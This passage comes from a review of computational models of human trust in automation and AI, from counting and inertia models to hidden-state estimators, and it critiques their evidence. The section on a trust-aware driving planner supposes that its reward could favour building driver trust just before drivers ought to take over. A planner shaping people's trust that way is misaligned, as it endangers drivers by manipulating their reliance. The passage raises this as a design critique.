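*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for AI systems that adjust to their users' trust, counts how often a user accepts or rejects the system's output, because asking for ratings interrupts people. These counts measure reliance rather than trust. The traveller who used a distrusted app on a box of tablets would have added one to the count for trust. The starting trust score comes from a questionnaire, and the scoring doesn't reverse the items about privacy worries, so people who worry more about privacy get a higher score.

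### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

The model predicted trust much more accurately for some of the 39 people than for others. Guo and Yang clustered them into three groups by prediction error and average trust (on a logarithmic scale). "Bayesian decision makers" reacted to successes and failures roughly as the model predicted, and their trust became steadier over time. "Oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, and four people hardly ever moved from the bottom of the scale.

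The first label, "Bayesian decision maker", is too strong. It means only that the weighted model fits a person well. That model allows failures to count three times as much as successes, and a person with this label can still end up 15 points below the right belief.

The same three groups appeared in two later experiments. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses. At each house, a drone recommended either going straight in, which was quicker, or sending an armoured vehicle first, which was safer. A recommendation counted as a success if following it led to a better result than ignoring it. The model's predictions of trust were off by an average of 12.7 points, but it received a trust rating after each of the first 20 houses and then after every fifth. Before the experiment,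 disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups did. Oscillators felt more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, classified 91 of 130 people as Bayesian decision makers and put 25 and 14 in the other two groups. They also tried to predict people's type from a survey taken beforehand. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would be right 70% of the time, so a useful prediction has to be more accurate than that.

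The agreement between the three experiments is limited evidence that the types are stable, because Yang worked on all three and the sorting method makes some of the result likely in advance. Sorting by prediction error and average trust will tend to separate people whom the model fits badly from people with low trust, whatever the cause. Chung and Yang note that other researchers' clusterings produced two types. The experiments also don't show whether someone who is an oscillator with one drone would be one with a chatbot, or with the same drone a month later. Researchers would need to test the same people twice to learn how far the types reflect lasting differences between people rather than how they behaved in one session.

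### Updating during a task

The original model updates trust only after a task ends, but someone who sees a robot swing a tile towards an obstacle may lose trust before then. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) updated the counts 20 times during each task. A person first showed a robot arm how to carry a tile past an obstacle. The researchers used these demonstrations to train a function that scored every later movement between −1 and 1. Scores above a threshold counted as successes and the rest as failures, and older evidence gradually lost weight.

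In the first test run, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% by the halfway point and then rose to 21%. The participant rated his trust only at the end of each run, so nobody knows whether it really dipped in the middle. The researchers could compare only the final estimates:

| Run | Reported trust | Error of the original model | Error when updating during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5.6 points | 9.3 points |
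| 2 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10% | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The robot delivered the tile in the first two runs and failed in the third and fourth. The original model's estimate hardly changed after those failures and stayed just below 30%. The new model did much better, but it also grades each success and failure and discounts old evidence, so we can't tell from the table whether more frequent updating made the difference. The test also had only one participant, a 25-year-old man who had worked with robots.

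Dagdanov and colleagues point out that the fitted weight was higher for failures (4.54) than for successes (3.79), in line with earlier work. Their formula partly guarantees this result, because it multiplies the success weight by the score, which is at most 1, and the failure weight by an exponential that is never below 1. Even if the two weights were equal, a failure would count at least as much as a success.

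Another extension, *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), accounts for what users hear from each other. When a user learns how much a teammate trusts a drone, the model adds to α if the teammate trusts it more than the user does and to β if the teammate trusts it less. The amount depends on the size of the gap and on how much the user trusts the teammate. Fifteen pairs of people worked with two drones over 15 sessions. Including second-hand experience reduced the model's average error from 8.5 points to 5.7 for the better drone and from 10.7 to 8.2 for the worse one. Some improvement was almost certain, because the fuller model fits six numbers to 16 ratings per drone and the researchers scored it on those same ratings.

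### Same totals, same trust

In the worked example, the failure came third. If it had come first, trust would have dropped to 0.462 and then risen to 0.588. If it had come last, trust would have reached 0.714 and then dropped to 0.588. The final value is the same in every order because it depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures.

The model therefore can't reproduce, with any choice of weights, the lasting effects of timing that some experiments found. Freel and colleagues' participants ended with less trust when a severe error came last, and Nourani and colleagues' entomologists gave lower estimates when the errors came first.

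For hysteresis, the model, like the benchmark, produces a temporary lag when reliability changes, but it can't produce a difference between people whose records have the same totals. In the coloured-squares experiment by Holland and colleagues, the improving aid and the declining aid had the same totals by the end, so the model would predict the same final trust in both for people with the same starting values and weights.

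ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) trace the problem to the Beta model's assumption that the chance of success is fixed. The usual fix is to shrink the old counts before adding each new outcome. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tested several rates of forgetting on records of negotiations between language-model agents, some of them adversaries. Keeping 90% of the old evidence after each episode detected 91.0% of the adversaries, compared with 89.8% when keeping all of it and 86.5% when keeping half.

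That is a reason to build forgetting into software, but we learn little about people from it. Forgetting could explain why a late error leaves trust lower, but it makes the entomologists' behavior harder to explain, since they seem to have given the early evidence extra weight. It also removes one of the model's three regularities, because the total stops growing and changes in trust eventually stop shrinking.

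### What the weights measure

Failures can deserve more weight than successes because they are better evidence, so a high wf/ws is not necessarily a sign of negativity bias. The user in the earlier example overlooks half the errors of an assistant that is right 80% of the time. With equal weights, their trust would settle at 90%. It would settle at the correct 80% only if each failure weighed 2.25 times as much as each success. If the user did correct for the errors they overlook in this way, a researcher who fitted the model to their ratings and read wf/ws as a measure of bias would wrongly conclude that they had a large one.

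Researchers could separate the two explanations by making every error obvious to one group and letting the other group find the errors themselves, while keeping accuracy and question difficulty the same for both. If the ratio fell to 1 in the first group, the extra weight on failures would have reflected how informative they were.

The weights also depend partly on how people use the rating scale. Chung and Yang's system was right 62% to 70% of the time, and among their Bayesian decision makers the average success weight was higher than the average failure weight. These people may have been lenient, but someone who thinks a system is right 65% of the time and rates it 75 out of 100 will also get a higher weight for successes without being lenient.

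Using a single weight for all successes is also a simplification. Yang and colleagues found a contrast effect, in which right advice raised trust more when it corrected the user's mistake. The model would need at least two weights for successes to reproduce this effect.

### A Beta distribution for a rating

In the benchmark, the Beta distribution describes how unsure a user is about a system's accuracy, and under Bayes' rule this uncertainty shrinks as evidence builds up. Guo and Yang instead use the distribution to describe the scatter of the ratings themselves. Their reasons are mostly practical. Its values stay between 0 and 1, as ratings do, and its mean behaves as the three findings require.

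There is no reason to expect someone's ratings to vary less as their evidence grows. A user may be quite sure after 1,000 answers that an assistant is right 80% of the time and still put the slider at 76 one day and 84 the next. But with the weights of 20 and 50 that Guo and Yang use in one illustration, the predicted ratings would have a standard deviation of only about one point after 80 successes and 20 failures. Dagdanov and colleagues list this growing confidence in the predictions as a limitation of their own version of the model.

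The fitted numbers are easy to misread. Multiplying both starting values and both weights by ten leaves expected trust the same after every outcome and only narrows the spread around it. The absolute size of the weights therefore reflects how scattered the ratings are, while the speed of learning depends on the weights relative to the starting values. Chung and Yang's oscillators had tiny weights even though their trust moved more than anyone else's, probably because the model can fit such scattered ratings only by keeping both counts small.

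## Models with inertia, thresholds and hidden states

In the counting model, a right answer always raises trust, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the final level of trust. But an operator's trust can keep falling after a fault has passed, and two operators who trust a machine equally may use it quite differently. To reproduce these patterns, a model needs to include more than counts of right and wrong answers.

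### Trust that keeps falling after a fault

Lee and Moray's model of their simulated pasteurisation plant predicts trust on each trial partly from trust on the trial before. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, summarise the finding behind it. Trust depended on the current fault and the plant's current performance, but also on recent faults, recent performance and recent trust. As an equation,

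trust = φ × last trust + a × performance + b × last performance − c × fault − d × last fault + random error

The number φ measures inertia, which is how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. Gao and Lee take a value of 0.5 from the earlier work, so half of any shortfall in trust would remain one trial later if nothing else affected trust.

Suppose trust is steady at 80 out of 100, and a fault lowers it by 16 points at once and by another 12 on the next trial. If trust also regains half the gap to 80 on each later trial, it falls to 64, then to 60, and then climbs to 70, 75 and 77.5. Trust is lowest after a trial on which the machine worked perfectly, which the counting model can't reproduce. The delay may be reasonable, because a plant reacts slowly and an operator may still be dealing with the consequences of a fault one trial later.

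In this equation, the fiftieth fault lowers trust by the same amount as the first, and trust recovers from both at the same speed, however much the operator has learned in between. The counting model does not have this weakness.

### When the latest answers count most

A simpler rule with inertia moves a belief part of the way towards each outcome:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

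The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. A user whose belief starts at 80% then sees three right answers and one wrong one. Their belief ends at 68% if the error comes first, after falling to 56%, and at 60% if the error comes last, after rising to 85%.

The order of the answers matters here even if the two rates are equal, because each new answer reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. With a single rate of 0.2, after ten answers the latest has 20% of the weight in the belief, the first answer 3% and the starting belief 11%.

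Giving recent outcomes more weight can be reasonable. With a single rate of 0.1, the rule gives the same beliefs as the earlier calculation for a user who suspects that the assistant may change. With unequal rates, belief keeps fluctuating around the same long-run level that unequal weights produce in the counting model.

The rule can't explain the entomologists who gave lasting weight to early errors. One of the models that Biswas and colleagues tested could, because it weakens any evidence that contradicts what the user currently believes. Suppose a user starts with five imagined successes and five imagined failures. They count a wrong answer that contradicts their belief as 0.6 of a failure and 0.4 of a success, and a right answer that contradicts it as 0.6 of a success and 0.4 of a failure. After three right answers and then three wrong ones, they would put the AI's accuracy at 58%. If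 the three wrong answers came first, they would put it at 45%.

### Switching between automatic and manual control

Gao and Lee mainly studied when operators switch a machine on or off. They started from decision field theory, which describes a decision as a preference that builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it crosses a threshold. They extended the theory from single decisions to a series in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

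In their model, trust moves gradually towards the operator's belief about how well the automation works:

trust = (1 − s) × last trust + s × belief about the automation + random variation

Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual control in the same way. The preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the automation keeps using it until this preference falls below −θ, and one working by hand continues until it rises above θ.

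The table traces one cycle in which reliability falls from 90% to 30% and then rises again, ten points at a time. Self-confidence stays at 60, the boundaries are 15 points either side of it, *s* is 0.5, and the operator always knows the current reliability. (The example leaves out random variation.)

| Reliability | Trust while falling | Control while falling | Trust while rising | Control while rising |
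|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | Automatic | 80 | Automatic |
| 80% | 85 | Automatic | 71 | Manual |
| 70% | 78 | Automatic | 61 | Manual |
| 60% | 69 | Automatic | 52 | Manual |
| 50% | 59 | Automatic | 45 | Manual |
| 40% | 50 | Automatic | 40 | Manual |
| 30% | 40 | Manual | – | – |

The cycle shows hysteresis in both trust and use. Trust lags behind reliability, so at 60% reliability it is 69 on the way down and 52 on the way up. If reliability then stayed at 60%, trust would converge on 60 in both cases, but the difference in use would remain. Trust would equal self-confidence, so neither operator would have a reason to switch, and one would keep using the automation while the other kept working by hand. Only a random fluctuation large enough to cross a boundary would change that. A researcher who saw only their behaviour might conclude that the operator working by hand had never regained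 trust.

The example assumes that the operator can watch the automation while working by hand. When operators can't do this, their belief in the model drifts back towards its starting value. Someone who began as an enthusiast would therefore eventually try the automation again without seeing any new evidence.

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant, some with helpful sounds and others with meaningless noise. Faults in either the automatic or the manual control grew larger over ten trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how the operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. However, the researchers chose some of its settings to fit these same data, so the result doesn't show how well it would predict new operators' behaviour.

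The data support the thresholds better than the inertia. Operators mostly spent a whole trial in one mode. When the researchers removed the threshold, their simulated operators kept switching modes, and the fit in one condition fell from 79% to 6%. The fit hardly changed when they made trust respond immediately to beliefs (77%) or beliefs respond immediately to reliability (80%). Apparently either lag could make up for the loss of the other, so we can't tell from these data whether operators were slow to notice a change or slow to adjust their trust after noticing it. The threshold could also partly reflect the effort of switching modes.

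### Estimating trust from behaviour

Someone supervising a robot can't stop every few seconds to rate their trust. *OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) treats trust as a hidden state and estimates it from what a computer can observe. It uses both the robot's performance, which should raise or lower trust, and whether the supervisor steps in, which should depend on trust.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a supervisor's trust is high, and that supervisors step in during 10% of short intervals when their trust is high and 40% when it is low. If the supervisor steps in during the next interval, the chance that their trust is high falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.12), or 37%. If they don't, it rises to 78%. OPTIMo makes this kind of inference for a continuous range of trust, with separate settings for each person.

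Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes the data behind it. Twenty-one robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone that was supposed to follow coastlines, roads and forest paths. The computer recorded when the drone lost sight of a boundary, when the supervisor took over the steering, and when the target changed, which could be an innocent reason for taking over. Supervisors also pressed buttons to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated it after each one-minute session. From all this, OPTIMo inferred how much each person trusted the drone from moment to moment. Xu reports that it predicted people's ratings more accurately than several earlier models did. (It did worse in Guo and Yang's comparison, where it had no record of interventions.)

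In these data, reported trust was closely related to interventions, more so than to the drone's failures. But when people repeated the same flights, their trust ratings changed while they intervened about as often as before. A model that relied on interventions alone would have missed that change. The "trust gained" and "trust lost" buttons were also imperfect evidence, since several people found it hard to resist pressing them and remembered pressing them by accident.

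A model that treats trust as a hidden state still has to specify what that state represents. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, argue that computational models usually reduce trust to reliability. But a reliable robot might reach its goal in a way its user can't understand, or pursue a goal the user doesn't share. Their framework tracks which explanations of the robot's behaviour a person considers possible. That person can lose trust even after the robot successfully completes a task, if its method suggests that it is pursuing a different goal.

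### A car that plans around its driver's trust

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that uses an estimate of the driver's trust to choose a route. The planner observes the car's position, the type of incident ahead and whether the car handles it safely. It treats trust ratings as imperfect measurements of the driver's hidden trust, and predicts from that trust whether the driver will take over at the next incident. The method, a partially observable Markov decision process, chooses the actions with the best expected result when part of the situation is hidden.

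To learn how trust changes, the researchers showed 100 people online videos of a car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Participants said whether they would take over, watched what happened next and rated their trust. Trust tended to rise when they left the car in control and to stay level or fall when they took over. A model that used trust to predict takeovers fitted the data better than one that left trust out. But for ethical reasons the videos contained no crashes or near-crashes, so the planner had no data on how people react when the car fails.

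When the planner's calculation included trust, it chose a route with the truck first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. It put the pedestrian first and the truck last when trust was left out. The planner earned points when the car handled an incident by itself, and the most points for a pedestrian, so building trust on easier incidents first could raise its score.

Twenty-two people then tried the routes in a driving simulator, 11 on each. The car earned significantly more points with the people on the trust-based route, which mainly means that they took over less. Both routes were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test a car that adapts to its driver. Average trust on the trust-based route fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car could handle both safely and a simple count of its successes would have predicted a rise.

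Fewer takeovers did no harm here because the researchers had made the car able to handle every incident. With a less reliable car, the same reward could favour a route that makes drivers trust the car just before they ought to take over. A planner meant to keep trust accurate would need a reward for takeovers that prevent an accident.

### Learning to read a misleading confidence figure

In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, only the AI's stated confidence showed when it was likely to be right, so a tally of its successes and failures didn't help. With the standard AI, whose confidence was neither too high nor too low, it was best to accept answers given with more than 50% confidence. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. A fourth AI had its confidence reversed, so it was usually right when it stated low confidence. The table shows how often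 people correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| AI's stated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The model behind the learning rates described earlier combines baseline trust with the weight people give to stated confidence, called sensitivity:

log odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of its stated confidence

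The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 50% has log odds of zero. A negative sensitivity means treating high confidence as a bad sign.

Over 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 with every AI except the reversed one. These averages imply that people ended up accepting the overconfident AI's answers when its confidence was above about 66%, and the underconfident AI's when it was above about 29%. Both cut-offs were fairly close to the best ones. The model correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements.

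The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups. These people's average sensitivity ended at almost exactly zero, compared with −2.15 for the successful learners. They seem to have learned to ignore the figure without learning to read it backwards, although an average near zero could also come from people leaning in opposite directions.

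In the model, the successful learners also had much higher learning rates for sensitivity, which Li and Steyvers treat as the mechanism behind the difference. Part of that result follows from defining learners by their accuracy late in the task, since someone can score well with a reversed AI only by changing how they read its confidence. The rates describe what the learners did differently, but don't show whether the others missed the pattern, doubted it or stopped trying.

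### Teammates who drift apart

Most of these models describe one person and one machine. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulate team members who each have their own experience of an automated system, take turns and talk to each other. They distinguish convergent trust, which ends up at similar levels wherever people start, from contingent trust, in which small early differences can lead to quite different levels.

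In Renata and Lee's simulations, team members' levels of trust did not converge, and neither did those in the human data used for comparison. Researchers have generally assumed that trust within a team converges, but their studies typically last hours or days.

In an invented example, two astronauts' trust in a system differs by four points. The more trusting one uses the system more and sees it work more often, which widens the gap by 20% a week. If their conversations then close 30% of the gap each week, less than one point will remain after ten weeks. If they close only 10%, the gap will grow to almost nine points.

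Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or shared displays of how the automation has performed. A shared display would give the more sceptical astronaut evidence they would otherwise get only by using the system. If two people use the system for different work, their trust should not necessarily converge, because the system may deserve more trust for one person's work than for the other's.

### Eighteen models and ten reports

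To find out which model best describes a given person, Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to each person's ten reports on a task. They scored each model on how closely it matched the reports, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

The share of sequences a model wins depends partly on which other models it is compared with. Thirteen of the models predict all ten reports from the starting belief and the AI's record. When only these were compared, the flat line won 35.5% of the 656 sequences, the model with separate learning rates won 26.1%, and the plain counting model won 0.9%. The other five models have more information because they predict each change from the person's actual previous report. Adding them barely changed the flat line's share, which fell to 34.0%, but reduced the share for separate learning rates to 13.4%.

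The researchers' test with artificial reports, mentioned earlier for separate learning rates, covered seven models, with 25 sequences from each.

| Model that generated the reports | Sequences traced to the right model |
|---|---|
| Flat line | 60% |
| Belief moves only when the Bayesian change is large enough | 48% |
| Separate learning rates for good and bad news | 40% |
| Report stays partly at its last value | 16% |
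| Counting, with one weight for all evidence | 8% |
| Weighted counting with forgetting | 4% |
| Weighted counting with rounded reports | 4% |

These figures are rough because there were only 25 sequences per model. The 60% could plausibly be anything from about 40% to 80%, and the 4% is a single sequence. They still affect how the wins should be interpreted. Weighted counting with forgetting won only 24 of the 656 real sequences, but this is almost no evidence that few people forget old answers. If the method recognises only 4% of the sequences this model produces, it would find about 26 even if all 656 people's reports on a task came from the model.

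When a model fits a sequence best, that is also weak evidence for the model's mechanism. Suppose half of all sequences come from people with separate learning rates and half from people who forget. The method correctly labels 40% of the first group. If it also gave 30% of the second group the same label by mistake, only 57% of the sequences with that label would come from people with separate rates. To interpret a label, researchers need to know how often the method gives it by mistake to sequences generated by each of the other models.

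The plain counting model predicted that only 5% of reports would stay the same as the one before, so it does not describe what people report. A model can also reproduce the overall pattern but seldom be the best description of a single person. The model with rounded reports predicted that 67% would stay the same, almost exactly the real share, but it was the best description of only 4.6% of the sequences.

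The flat-line label was also fairly consistent across tasks. When a person's other two sequences both had it, the third did too in 82% of cases, compared with 11% when neither did. The label evidently reflects something about the person, or at least about how they behave during one session.

The models would be easier to tell apart with longer sequences, and with right and wrong answers arranged so that the models predict different results. Suppose an experimenter showed everyone seven right answers and three wrong ones, with the errors first for half the participants and last for the rest. If people start at 80% and follow the rule with learning rates of 0.1 after right answers and 0.3 after wrong ones, they would finish at 65% in the first group and 31% in the second. The counting model predicts no difference, whatever its weights. The experimenter could then compare the two groups' averages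 without working out which model fits each person.
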